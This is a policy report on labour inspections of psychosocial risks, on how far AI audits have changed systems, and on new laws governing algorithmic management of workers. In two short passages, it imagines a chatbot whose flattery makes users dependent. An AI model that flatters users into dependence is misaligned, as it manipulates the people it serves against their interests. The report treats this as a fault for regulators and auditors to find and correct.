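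### An improvement notice for an AI system

Italy's data protection authority issued something close to a labour inspector's notice in spring 2023. It ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority then listed what the company had to do before it could resume, including a clearer privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, and an age check. OpenAI restored the service within about a month. The authority could check many of these measures by opening the website, but it is harder to check whether a company has changed how a model behaves.

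Suppose that in 2028 an authority tests a program for ranking job applicants with 1,000 pairs of applications. The two applications in each pair are identical except that one mentions a year of parental leave. In 180 pairs, the leave costs the applicant a place on the shortlist. A notice to the provider might read as follows:

| Part of the notice | Content |
|---|---|
| Provision | Article 9, on managing risks to fundamental rights |
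| Reason | The provider never assessed how the program treats career breaks, and the test found 180 lost places in 1,000 pairs |
| Required result | Parental leave costs an applicant a place in fewer than 5 per cent of pairs |
| Required process | The provider assesses other kinds of career break and repeats the test before each new version |
| Deadline | 15 working days to correct or withdraw the program |
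| Verification | The authority tests the corrected program with new pairs that the provider has not seen |

The notice sets a measurable result as well as a procedure, something a labour inspector can rarely do for workload. The authority still has to allow for chance. With a program whose true rate is 5 per cent, 50 applicants in 1,000 would lose their places on average, but the program might do better in a particular test. If the authority accepts no more than 38 lost places in 1,000, that program will pass only about 4 per cent of the time, while one that the provider has improved to 3 per cent will pass about 94 per cent of the time.

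The provider might fix the program so that it no longer penalises parental leave but still penalises part-time work, which affects many of the same people. Some of the new pairs should therefore differ in related features. The authority also needs proof that customers are using the corrected version. The notice should apply to later versions too, because otherwise the provider could bring the fault back in the next update.

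A notice to the supermarket chain might instead order managers to read applications before rejecting them. The program's log would show whether anyone had opened each application, but a manager can open 200 in ten minutes without reading any. The log would also show that speed, and the inspector would then have to ask recruiters what actually happens, as a labour inspector asks nurses about the night shift.

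If a chatbot makes users dependent, the authority could measure this behaviour just as precisely but might have no provision to cite, because the high-risk rules do not cover most companion chatbots. The Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they seriously distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. That is hard to prove when the harm to most users is small. The employer's general duty in British law is broad enough to cover a small harm to many workers, and an equivalent duty for AI providers would give the authority a provision to cite.

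## Whether inspections change conditions and health

After an inspector visits an overloaded call centre, the manager might understand stress better, write a proper risk assessment or hire two more operators. All three are effects of the inspection, but only hiring shortens the queue of calls. *Psychosocial working environment* (Hansen et al., Nordic Council of Ministers, 2015), which compares inspection in five countries, ranks such effects on a seven-step "impact ladder". The table lists the steps as reproduced in *Labour inspections and the prevention of psychosocial risks at work* (Weissbrodt and Giauque, 2017), with the call centre as an example.

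| Step | What changes | In a call centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knowledge | The manager learns that the law covers excessive workload |
| 2 | Attitudes | The manager thinks it worth acting on |
| 3 | The firm's own safety work | A risk assessment covers workload |
| 4 | Technology and work processes | The rota provides more operators at busy times |
| 5 | Exposure | Each operator takes fewer calls an hour |
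| 6 | Accidents and work-related illness | Fewer operators develop depression because of work |
| 7 | General health | Staff are healthier and absent less often |

A firm can stop at any step. The manager may write the risk assessment and leave the rota alone, or improve the rota and see no change in absence, because people also fall ill for reasons unrelated to work. Hansen and colleagues therefore advised inspectorates to measure their impact on the first five steps. Research on accidents has mostly measured step 6 instead, because employers have to record injuries, while nobody routinely records how often a worker reaches past a machine guard.

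### Injuries

*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled twelve studies of injuries. Inspected workplaces had a relative risk of 0.75 compared with uninspected ones, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.57 to 0.97. At that ratio, a factory that would otherwise have had eight injuries a year would have six. Five studies of compliance gave a relative risk of 0.68 for breaking safety rules, but the interval of 0.45 to 1.01 just includes no effect.

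These averages combine very different studies. One followed American coal mines in the 1970s, another looked at crashes involving trucking companies, and a third related injuries across Europe to the number of inspections per employee. More than 99 per cent of the variation between the results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The average of 25 per cent is therefore of little use for predicting what a visit would achieve in a particular country or industry.

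The estimate also depends on how researchers combine the studies. Schubert and colleagues updated a review of research published up to early 2017. They misquote the review's odds ratio for injuries as 0.65, which lies outside the interval they give for it, 0.73 to 0.93. The original figure was 0.83, and 0.65 was the review's result for compliance. When Schubert and colleagues pooled ten of the older injury studies, leaving out some that used overlapping data, they got an odds ratio of 0.72. The two newer injury studies they added gave 0.89.

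Most of this research compares workplaces that inspectors chose with ones they did not. Inspectors often choose a workplace after a bad year, when injuries would probably have fallen anyway. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided this problem by comparing 409 workplaces that California's inspectorate had picked at random with 409 similar ones that had been eligible for a random inspection but had not received one.

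In testimony to Congress the same year, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on sales, credit ratings, employment, wages or the firms' survival. The later study of OSHA's targeting programme, which also relied on random selection, found a 9 per cent reduction in serious injuries. A reduction in injuries of about a tenth is therefore a better guess for the effect of one inspection of a hazardous American workplace than the pooled figure of a quarter.

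Schubert and colleagues found that inspections that ended in an order improved risk management and reduced injuries more than those without one, and that high penalties improved safety but low ones did not. In one American study, repeat offences became less frequent after inspections at firms with 250 or more employees but more frequent at those with up to 20. Another found that inspecting one site did not necessarily make the company's other sites safer.

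Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues (2013), in *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, concluded from low to very low quality evidence that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not in the short term. They found no study that had measured exposure to chemical or physical hazards, and Schubert and colleagues found none on occupational disease. Even for traditional hazards, then, the good evidence concerns accidents, which an employer can often prevent with a guard or a rail.

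### What changed in Swiss firms

*Preventing psychosocial risks at work*, published by Weissbrodt, Arial and colleagues in 2018, was the first controlled study of psychosocial inspections. From 2014, as part of a national campaign, Swiss inspectors raised stress, harassment and similar hazards during their ordinary visits. The researchers surveyed 185 firms shortly before a visit and again a year later, and did the same with 161 firms that received no visit. In each firm they questioned the person who knew most about health and safety, nearly always a manager.

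The inspectors discussed psychosocial hazards in 97 per cent of the visits and required measures in 49 per cent. About a third of the firms said the visit had led to measures. The table shows the median scores on six scales, each running from 0 to 12.

| Scale | Uninspected firms, before and after | Inspected firms, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to prevent psychosocial risks | 4.0 → 4.5 | 5.5 → 7.0 |
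| Willingness to prevent them | 9.6 → 8.8 | 9.6 → 10.4 |
| Management of health and safety | 8.0 → 8.5 | 9.0 → 10.0 |
| Specific psychosocial measures | 4.4 → 5.6 | 6.0 → 7.2 |
| Worker participation | 5.3 → 6.7 | 6.7 → 7.3 |
| Improvement of working conditions | 7.3 → 8.0 | 8.0 → 8.0 |

Managers at the inspected firms felt more able and more willing to act, and the firms' general safety management improved. The evidence on safety management is fairly strong. After adjusting for starting scores, small inspected service firms ended 2.02 points above small uninspected ones, with a standard error of 0.37.

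The evidence on specific measures, such as a procedure for dealing with bullying, is weaker. The median rose by 1.2 points in both groups. Weissbrodt and colleagues report a significant effect in large service firms, but they compared every group with small uninspected service firms. Large inspected service firms were 1.36 points ahead of that baseline, and large uninspected ones were 0.81 points ahead. The 0.55-point difference between them is about the size of either figure's standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

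The researchers analysed each measure separately and found that visits made firms more likely to adopt written rules on psychosocial risks, decide who was responsible for them, offer confidential counselling and record working hours. Visits had no measurable effect on how firms organised work, on working time or on staffing. They did not increase worker participation, and managers reported no change in employees' exposure.

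These firms seem to have done roughly what inspectors asked. The Swiss Federal Court had confirmed that inspectors could, in certain cases, require an employer to provide a confidential adviser, and a market for such advisers then developed. The law on recording working hours also changed during the study, and inspectors paid particular attention to it. By contrast, inspectors seldom asked for a risk assessment that included psychosocial hazards. They might have had more effect on staffing if they had asked about it more often, though employers would probably have resisted more.

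The study probably makes inspection look somewhat more effective than it was. The visits were not randomly assigned, the inspected firms were already better at the start, and inspectors' training had advised them to begin with cases that were not too difficult. The government department that coordinated the campaign also evaluated it, and managers who had recently met an inspector may have wanted to sound willing. The lack of any effect on working conditions is more convincing because these biases would have tended to produce an apparent effect.

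### The Norwegian trial

Researchers in Norway tested inspection more rigorously. They randomly assigned municipal home care services to an inspection, a workshop or neither, and 96 municipalities took part. They then used surveys of the care workers to find out whether inspection had improved working conditions.

In 30 municipalities, two inspectors were to visit the home care office after three weeks' notice, complete a standard checklist, give advice and order the service to correct any breach. They did not go into clients' homes. In another 31, managers and employee representatives attended a half-day workshop for five to seven services, where they presented their own problems and inspectors advised them. The remaining 35 municipalities continued as usual.

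Inspectors visited 29 of the 30 municipalities studied in *Do regulatory tools instigate measures to prevent work-related psychosocial and ergonomic risk* (Johannessen, Knardahl and colleagues, 2022). They found breaches in 28, with an average of seven each, and issued at least one order to all 28. Managers and employee representatives rated the usefulness of the visits at 4.1 out of 5.

After the inspections, 35 of 36 managers in the inspected services said they had taken or were planning measures to improve the working environment, compared with 42 of 52 in the control group. When asked what kind, 27 of the 35 (77 per cent) mentioned identifying hazards and assessing risks, compared with 20 of the 42 (48 per cent). The inspected managers were no more likely to mention a plan for managing health and safety systematically. These answers again concern step 3, and they mix measures already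 taken with those only planned.

Finnanger Garshol and colleagues found no favourable effect of inspection on any of the psychosocial or physical conditions they measured among care workers after 6 and 12 months. In a companion paper, *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave*, Finnanger Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues (2024) found no significant effect on health or sick leave. The table shows some of the results for inspection. For workload and distress, a positive number means that the inspected services did worse than the control group.

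| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Workload after 6 months (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.17 |
| Workload after 12 months (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.11 | −0.02 to 0.24 |
| Mental distress after 12 months (scale of 1 to 4) | +0.03 | −0.06 to 0.12 |
| Days of sick leave for muscle and joint disorders, over 18 months | 0.82 times as many | 0.42 to 1.60 |
| Days of sick leave for psychological disorders, over 18 months | 1.08 times as many | 0.35 to 3.31 |

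The workshops at first appeared to give workers more control over decisions and over the intensity of their work, and to make their managers' leadership more empowering. These effects were no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had made 76 comparisons, covering 19 psychosocial conditions at two points in time for two interventions. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about four of these would look significant by chance.

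Finnanger Garshol and colleagues think the workshops deserve further study and note that the three improvements are related, since a manager who encourages independence gives people more control. But errors in the answers to related questions also tend to occur together. If the workshop group happened to include more people who felt independent that month, all three scores would have risen.

### How far to trust the null result

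The trial may have found no effect on sick leave because it was unable to detect one. The interval for absence due to psychological disorders runs from a fall of almost two-thirds to more than a tripling. The researchers had records for 1,202 people, but only about a tenth took sick leave for a psychological disorder during the 18 months. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about steps 6 and 7.

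The workload result is much more precise. Berthelsen and colleagues treated 5 points out of 100 on a similar questionnaire as the smallest difference that matters, or 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The Norwegian intervals rule out an improvement of that size at both follow-ups. After 12 months, the largest improvement consistent with the data is 0.02 points.

That precision could be misleading if the respondents were unrepresentative. Only 42 per cent of the 3,985 employees completed the first survey, and about 65 per cent of these had dropped out a year later. The drop-out rate was nearly the same in all three groups, so it probably did not create a large difference between them, but it could have hidden one. For example, inspections could have made the worst services just bearable enough for overloaded nurses to stay. Those nurses would have remained in the survey and made the inspected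 services look worse, while similar nurses in the control group would have resigned and left the survey.

The pandemic is unlikely to fully explain the lack of improvement. The six-month surveys also showed none, and most of them were completed before Norway closed its schools in March 2020, because the visits took place between May and October 2019. The pandemic also affected both inspected and uninspected services. It may still have stopped managers from carrying out their plans in the second half of the follow-up year. Several municipalities were also merging with their neighbours at the time, which would have distracted them.

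One inspection may be too little to change conditions, or a year may be too short to see an effect. Injuries seem to fall only about three years after an inspection, and nobody knows whether workload takes as long to improve. A second visit to check on the risk assessment might have achieved more, although the trial did include follow-up of breaches, so the services could not just ignore them.

The inspectorate's standard checklist covered psychosocial and organisational conditions as well as lifting and posture, so the visits did not ignore stress. Finnanger Garshol and colleagues suspect that the law behind the checklist was too vague. They suggest requiring employers to have plans for dealing with particular hazards, such as high demands or contradictory roles. Inspectors could then order measures that address the nurses' problem more directly than another risk assessment would.

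The control group was also unusually active, with four in five of its managers reporting measures or plans of their own, perhaps because the researchers' questionnaire had prompted them. A trial measures only the difference between groups, so it would understate the value of inspection if the uninspected services had also been prompted to act. But managers in both groups said they were improving the working environment, and the intervals could be this narrow even if workload in the control group had hardly changed.

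Most plausibly, inspection made these services assess their risks, but the assessments did not lead to more staff or lighter schedules. Small municipal services may not have been able to afford either. Even willing employers find it hard to turn risk assessments into better conditions. Thorsen, Madsen and colleagues note in *Associations between the workplace-effort in psychosocial risk management and the employee-rating* that several workplace programmes to improve psychosocial conditions have failed to show an effect, and that some seem to have done more harm than good.

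### When a visit should work

Weissbrodt and Giauque used realist synthesis to look for the circumstances in which psychosocial inspections succeed. Reviewers use this method to study how a measure works, for whom and under what conditions, instead of averaging its effects. They found 25 publications from Europe, Australia and Canada. Four reported positive outcomes, two possibly positive outcomes, four mixed outcomes, and ten poor outcomes or none.

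Only five of the 25 had set out to evaluate outcomes, and most of the positive findings came from official reports that no journal had reviewed. No technique was consistently associated with success. Dialogue, advice and the threat of sanctions were each associated with good results in some places and poor results in others, so the setting seems to matter at least as much as the inspector's style.

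Results were best in the Nordic countries, where inspectors are trained in psychosocial hazards, talk to groups of employees, return to the same workplaces and can count on organised unions and employers. In Norway, inspected firms were better at assessing these risks and documenting their safety work, but an earlier comparison had found no significant difference in more specific psychosocial conditions. The later trial in home care took place in the same favourable setting, so good institutions are evidently not sufficient.

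In Danish case studies, some workplaces did what the inspector required and others did something different. Their response seemed to depend on whether people there agreed with the inspector's description of the problem and understood its causes. Inspectors could also strengthen the case of someone in the firm who already had a solution. For example, a ward manager who has been asking for another night nurse can use an inspector's order to get one. If nobody on the ward has a proposal, the ward may respond to the order only by writing a document.

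Inspectors also need to reach whoever controls the cause of a hazard. The Swedish inspectorate dealt with robberies at petrol stations by negotiating with the large oil companies whose brands the stations carried, while the press and interest groups added pressure. Most of the stations then took preventive measures (step 4). A home care manager whose budget comes from the municipal council has much less power to act than an oil company. Danish law also bars inspectors from intervening over some consequences of management decisions, such as job insecurity.

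Based on this evidence, a visit should be most likely to change working conditions if the inspector asks for a specific change in the work, the employer can afford it, employees support it and the inspector comes back to check. This is a hypothesis, because nobody has tested all four factors together. Return visits would also take up inspectors' time, which is already scarce.

### What AI audits have changed

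Research on the effects of AI audits is less developed than research on psychosocial inspection. In *AI auditing* (2024), an early attempt to assess these effects, Birhane and colleagues reviewed audits by academics, journalists, law firms, campaign groups, consultants and regulators. They concluded that only some had led to the accountability the auditors wanted, and found that regulators' audits were mostly procedural. Success depended on the audit's design and the institution behind it as well as its technical method. The researchers could not determine how the systems would have changed without the audits.

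Auditors' tools have the same gap. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2025), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners and examined 435 tools. Many of the tools help auditors set standards and evaluate systems, but they help much less with discovering harms or getting someone to act on the results.

The clearest improvements are at step 4, where the system itself changes. The three companies named in the Gender Shades audit reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women within about a year. Security testing can bring quicker results. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that operates a computer. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take over a user's session. OpenAI says it fixed them within one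 business day.

A security flaw is an unusually favourable case for an auditor because testers can demonstrate it, the company wants it gone, and one correction protects every user. Fixing it takes only engineers' time. An auditor who found that a chatbot's flattery made users dependent would be asking the provider to weaken something customers like, much as an inspector who finds work overload asks an employer to pay for more staff.

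Facebook's advertising system had a subtler fault. Outside researchers found that it showed housing and job advertisements to audiences skewed by race and sex, even when the advertiser had not asked for this. In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a US Department of Justice case over housing advertisements by agreeing to build a system that brings the audience for each advertisement closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. An independent reviewer checks whether the system meets the agreed targets.

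Imana, Shen and colleagues tested this system with real advertisements in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). The system reduced the skew, but it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement measures how often an advertisement appears rather than how many different people see it, and it allows Meta to reduce the disparity by showing the advertisement to fewer people in the favoured group. Meta could therefore meet its targets without showing housing advertisements to more people in the disadvantaged group.

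This evidence is better than most of the evidence on psychosocial inspection, because the researchers measured the system's behaviour instead of asking managers about it. But they evaluated the remedy, which followed years of research, press coverage and legal action, so they could not isolate the effect of any audit.

The effect of the audits is hard to isolate in the Dutch case too. The education agency had used a risk profile to select students for checks on their grants. It suspended the profile in 2023 after journalists reported that students with a migration background were accused of fraud unusually often. Audits then confirmed the bias, and in 2024 the government apologised and set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students. The audits probably helped the students get compensation, but they came too late to have caused the suspension.

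Where a law requires audits, the evidence mostly stops at step 3 or below. In New York, few employers published the required audits. Recent proposals have concentrated on method, including the 2026 schemes by Vadlamani and colleagues and by Brundage and colleagues, which set out what auditors should examine and how much access they need. Neither is a trial of whether audited systems become safer. No published study appears to have assigned AI audits to firms at random.

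### What a trial of AI audits would measure

A trial could follow the ladder. The table uses the example of programs that rank job applicants, and the fault being tested is that they penalize parental leave.

| Step | What researchers would measure in audited and unaudited firms |
|---|---|
| 1. Knowledge | Whether staff can say which applicants the program is likely to disadvantage |
| 2. Attitudes | Whether managers have set aside people and money to correct faults |
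| 3. Risk management | Whether the firm has added tests for career breaks and acts on the results |
| 4. The system | How often parental leave costs an applicant a place in paired test applications |
| 5. Exposure | How many real applicants the faulty version still ranks |
| 6. Harm | How many qualified applicants lose an interview because of the fault |
| 7. Wider effects | How long applicants take to find work, and what they earn |

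Steps 4 and 5 deserve most of the effort. The Swiss and Norwegian studies show that firms can make progress on the first three steps without changing anything for the people affected, and the Norwegian figures on sick leave show how quickly estimates become imprecise at the highest steps. AI researchers have an advantage at step 4 because they can send the same 1,000 pairs of applications to every program before and after the audit. As when an authority checks compliance with a notice, the pairs should be new to the provider and should also cover related features such as part-time work.

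The results should include the number of applicants shortlisted from each group, as well as the difference between the groups. Otherwise a provider could succeed by narrowing the difference through shortlisting fewer people who had never taken leave, which is close to what Meta's settlement allows.

Researchers running a trial of AI audits should randomise providers when the fault lies in the program, and employers when it lies in how managers use it. If they audited only some of the employers using a faulty program, a provider that corrected it after one audit would correct it for the unaudited employers as well, and the trial would find no difference between the two groups.

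There may be too few providers for a trial to detect the effect of audits. With ten providers audited and ten not, a trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if it were at least about 1.25 times the standard deviation between programs. Programs differ a great deal from one another, so it would help to measure each one before the audit and compare the changes. The authority could also audit all 20 providers within two years, in an order drawn by lot. Providers audited in the second year would then be the control group for the first, and none would be exempt.

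A trial among employers could be larger, but it would run into the Norwegian difficulties if it relied on surveys. For an outcome measured in standard deviations, the usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the smallest effect worth detecting, and the formula gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, n is 392 people per group. People who deal with the same employer tend to give similar answers, so the researchers have to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of respondents per employer. With 20 respondents per employer and an ICC of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95 and each group needs about 764 people from 39 employers. If 42 per cent of people responded and 65 per cent of those later dropped out, as in Norway, the researchers would have to invite about 5,200 people per group.

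Program logs would avoid most of these problems. They could show how many applications managers rejected without opening them, for all applicants, not just those who answer a survey. The law would have to give researchers access to the logs of both audited and unaudited firms, because firms that volunteer their logs probably have the least to hide.

The trial should last at least two years and record every new version of each program. The researchers must decide in advance what to do if they find a serious fault in an unaudited program, since they could hardly leave applicants exposed to it for the sake of the comparison. Telling the provider would in effect be auditing the program, but the researchers should still count it in the control group and accept that the trial will understate what audits achieve.

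## Labour inspectorates that inspect AI systems at work

In many warehouses, a program assigns each item to a worker and sets the time for fetching it. Researchers call this use of software to allocate, pace or monitor work "algorithmic management". To check whether the workers are overloaded, an inspector has to examine the program, because it does part of what a supervisor and a rota do elsewhere. Safety law already makes employers responsible for hazards in how they organise work, so a labour inspectorate can examine such a system without a law on AI.

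### How software produces overload

Pacing software often records how long each task takes, calculates an expected time from those records, and scores workers on whether they meet it. If the score affects pay or shifts, workers hurry. Their faster times then lower the expected time and the cycle repeats, even if no manager decided to make the work harder.

*Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System*, a 2020 investigation by the Chinese magazine *Renwu*, describes such a loop in food delivery. A former station manager for the delivery company Meituan recalled that riders had at most 60 minutes for a three-kilometre delivery in 2016, 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. For a rider who waited 15 minutes at the restaurant, the time left for the journey fell from 45 minutes to 23 over those two years. Riders said they broke traffic rules to avoid penalties for lateness. After the article appeared,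 Meituan promised them eight minutes of leeway. The time limits come from one manager's memory, but they show how a company can change the workload of all its riders with a single setting.

Software can also take away control that workers formally have over their work. In 2020 Spain's Supreme Court examined how the delivery platform Glovo had scored its riders, who were classed as self-employed and booked their own hours. The maximum score was 5, and a rider lost 0.3 points each time they were inactive during a slot they had booked. Riders with higher scores chose their slots first, so a rider who stayed at home on a booked evening would have a worse choice of hours later.

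Surveys seldom separate such systems from other uses of AI. Unions NSW's *AI fails to reduce workloads as unpaid overtime becomes further entrenched* (2026) reports that one in eight Australian workers have done more unpaid overtime since their workplace introduced AI. Some might have done so without AI, and the figure covers AI office assistants as well as scheduling software.

Many of these hazards depend on how the employer uses the software. Cefaliello, Moore and Donoghue (2023), in *Making algorithmic management safe and healthy for workers*, argue that regulators rely too much on "safety by design", making a product safe before anyone uses it. This works better for a car than for a scheduling program, which one employer can set to leave ten minutes between home care visits and another to leave none. Cefaliello and colleagues therefore want risk assessments before and during use, and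 a separate EU law on algorithmic management. The European Parliament asked the Commission for such a law in December 2025.

Algorithmic management can make an inspector's job easier because the software usually records workers' exposure to psychosocial hazards. A warehouse system, for example, can show how often workers needed more time than they were allowed. An inspector would still have to ask them how they kept up the rest of the time, since some may have skipped their breaks.

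### The New South Wales Act

The Australian state of New South Wales passed the Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act in February 2026. No other Australian jurisdiction had specifically regulated the risks of digital work systems (Zhang, Handisurya and Budhwani, *Australia*, 2026). SafeWork NSW, the state's labour inspectorate for health and safety, summarises the Act's changes to the state's general safety law in *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*.

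A "digital work system" is "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". The original bill also included software, but members of parliament removed the word because it might have covered ordinary email, according to Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*. The definition is still very broad and arguably covers a spreadsheet formula that shares out shifts.

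The new section 21A requires businesses to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that a digital work system does not endanger workers' health and safety through the way it allocates work. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) lists four risks that a business must consider:

- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for tracking performance
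- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawfully discriminatory practices or decisions

Mallesons reports that many commentators think the general duty of care already covered all this, but that the government wanted to remove any doubt. The list also makes the duty easier to enforce. In *Managing the use of Digital Work Systems in government agencies* (2026), Holding Redlich expects that a business could breach section 21A by failing to assess the four risks, even if nobody has been hurt. The firm also reads "allocation" as covering how long a worker has for a task, which would bring pacing under the section.

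An inspector could ask whether the business uses software to allocate work, how it assessed the effects on stress and fatigue, and how it checks that its precautions work. A business cannot answer by referring the inspector to its software supplier, because it cannot delegate the duty. The Act does not say when a workload becomes excessive, so employers may well raise the objection that Brazil's private schools made to NR-1.

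### Union officials and "reasonable assistance"

The most disputed part of the Act is a new power for union officials who hold a safety entry permit from the state's Industrial Relations Commission. They could require a business to give them "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect a digital work system. As SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* points out, they can already enter a workplace and inspect anything relevant to a suspected breach of safety law, including a digital work system.

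Looking at rostering software on a screen reveals little about why it gave one nurse nine home visits and another six, so someone has to explain it. Holding Redlich expects SafeWork NSW's guidelines on the power to require help to cover explanations of how a system works, data logs and demonstrations of how it allocates work. A company that refused to help could face a fine of up to A$66,770.

The official must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. An employer could lower a warehouse's target rate before the visit and raise it again afterwards, so the official should ask for the history of the settings as well as their current values.

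Employers object mainly to what union officials might see. The Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, argues in *NSW Government gives unions new digital power to access every workplace* that the power extends to emails, payroll and personnel files, health records and customer databases. It cites a poll of 1,021 people in which 75 per cent were worried about data breaches and only 5 per cent thought unions should investigate workplace technology.

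The power already has several limits. The system must be relevant to the suspected breach. The Policymaker's *Digitisation, not dehumanisation* replies to critics that the power does not give unions free rein over a company's sensitive technology. Zhang and colleagues add that a business need not help if doing so would break another law, and that permit holders face penalties for misusing what they learn.

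These limits answer most of the objection, but relevant and private data can be hard to separate. A delivery company's record of who received which order also contains customers' addresses. The guidelines could require the business to remove names and addresses first, as long as the official can check that it has removed nothing else.

### What is in force

As of December 2026, only the provisions that let SafeWork NSW prepare the guidelines appear to be in force. The duty on allocating work and the new union power take effect on a date the government has yet to announce, which must be at least a month after the guidelines are published. SafeWork NSW planned two rounds of targeted consultation, followed by four to six weeks of public consultation on a draft. If the public consultation began in mid-December, the new rules could not start before mid-February 2027. The state votes in March,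 and the opposition has promised to repeal the changes if it wins.

SafeWork NSW's own inspectors can already use the general duty of care. Holding Redlich reports that the inspectorate has committed to engaging about 20 specialists in psychosocial hazards, who will also deal with digital systems. That is a small team for a state with more than four million workers.

### Safe Work Australia's guidance

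Safe Work Australia is a national body that drafts model safety laws for the states and has no inspectors of its own. It published guidance on AI and digital technologies on 23 July 2026, according to Thomsons' *AI at work*. Under the guidance, employers are to manage the risks of these technologies by the same process as any other risk, and to consult workers throughout.

Safe Work Australia's *Example opportunities and risks of AI and digital technologies* (2026) warns that automating routine tasks can leave workers with only the demanding ones. It also warns that a company may introduce monitoring to check that drivers rest and later use it to punish them, and that workers may be responsible for a program's decisions they can't explain or override. Its suggested remedies include letting workers change their pace, switch tasks or pause. An inspector can check this in a few minutes by asking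 a worker to pause the system and watching what happens to the worker's score.

Employers must also review their controls before a change that is likely to create new risks, such as a software update. This could be difficult because suppliers push out some updates themselves, as FoodProcessing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace* notes. The employer may learn of a change only when workers complain. The employer could require advance notice in the contract, though a small firm may lack the bargaining power to insist on it.

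Under the model laws, designers of AI must also make their products as safe as is reasonably practicable and tell employers about the hazards they have identified. Australian safety law therefore already divides responsibility between provider and deployer.

An October review of the model laws called for a national strategy on AI, covering surveillance, work intensity and workers' loss of control, according to *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026) from the ACTU, the national union federation. In November the prime minister announced mandatory AI protections and a dedicated regulator, according to the ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*. Parliament will have to decide whether that regulator or the labour inspectorates should examine a rostering program.

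### European and British rules

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, deals with psychosocial hazards more directly than the AI Act. It applies to digital labour platforms, such as those for food delivery and taxi rides. A platform must evaluate the risks that its automated monitoring and decision-making systems pose to workers' safety and health, including psychosocial risks, and take preventive measures. It may not use these systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers. At least every two years, it must also evaluate, with workers' representatives, how the systems' decisions affect people.

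The directive also lets workers' representatives choose an expert to help them examine a system, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay the expert's reasonable costs. The New South Wales Act relies on the employer's assistance instead, and an employer's explanation may be less candid than an independent expert's.

However, the safety provisions protect only people with an employment relationship. A rider whom the platform treats as self-employed must first establish that they are an employee, although the directive makes this easier by requiring countries to presume employment where the facts show control and direction. In New South Wales, safety law also covers contractors, so a rider there would not have to establish employment first.

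The AI Act covers ordinary employers as well as platforms. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI for recruiting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and monitoring and evaluating performance. It also includes AI that allocates tasks, but only if the allocation is based on individual behaviour or personal traits. Unless it also evaluates workers, a program that sends each order to the nearest warehouse picker may therefore fall outside the list, even if it makes everyone work very fast.

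Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system, monitor how it operates and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties start in December 2027 along with the other rules on high-risk uses. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

Britain relies on its existing law. HSE states that the 1974 Act applies whatever the technology, and that employers must assess any use of AI that affects health and safety at work. It wants AI risk to be "no longer novel" and employers to manage it like any other risk. This approach covers new products as they appear, but HSE does not explain how the duty applies to software that overloads people. An inspector would have to work that out from the general rules on stress, which HSE has seldom enforced.

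| Law | Systems it covers | Main duty on employers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales Act | Algorithms, AI, automation and online platforms | Prevent harm from how the system allocates work | Only the provisions on guidelines in force |
| Platform Work Directive | Automated monitoring and decisions on labour platforms | Evaluate psychosocial risks and avoid undue pressure | Deadline for national law just passed |
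| AI Act | Listed uses of AI in hiring and managing workers | Inform workers, monitor the system, keep logs | Emotion ban in force; most duties start in December 2027 |
| Britain's 1974 Act | Any technology at work | Assess and reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable | In force |

HSE also checks workplace machinery as a market surveillance authority. If AI made a machine dangerous, HSE could investigate the factory that used the machine and then the manufacturer that supplied it. A rostering program is not machinery, so HSE could not use this authority to investigate its supplier.

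### Inspections of delivery platforms

Labour authorities have examined algorithms mostly to find out whether delivery riders were really employees. In Milan, the local labour inspectorate and a specialist unit of the Carabinieri, a national police force, investigated Just Eat, Glovo's Italian company Foodinho, Uber Eats and Deliveroo. The public bodies for social security and accident insurance took part, and prosecutors coordinated the criminal investigation. All four companies received inspection reports in February 2021 (Ispettorato Nazionale del Lavoro, *Assicurate tutele del lavoro subordinato per 60.000 riders*, 2021). The inspectorate announced that 60,000 riders would have the protections of employees.

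Spain's labour authorities took a similar approach. In 2022 they fined Glovo €79 million over the employment status of more than 10,600 riders. To win such a case, inspectors have to show that the platform directs the work, but not that the pace is harmful. Rules on scores and slots are good evidence that the platform directs the work.

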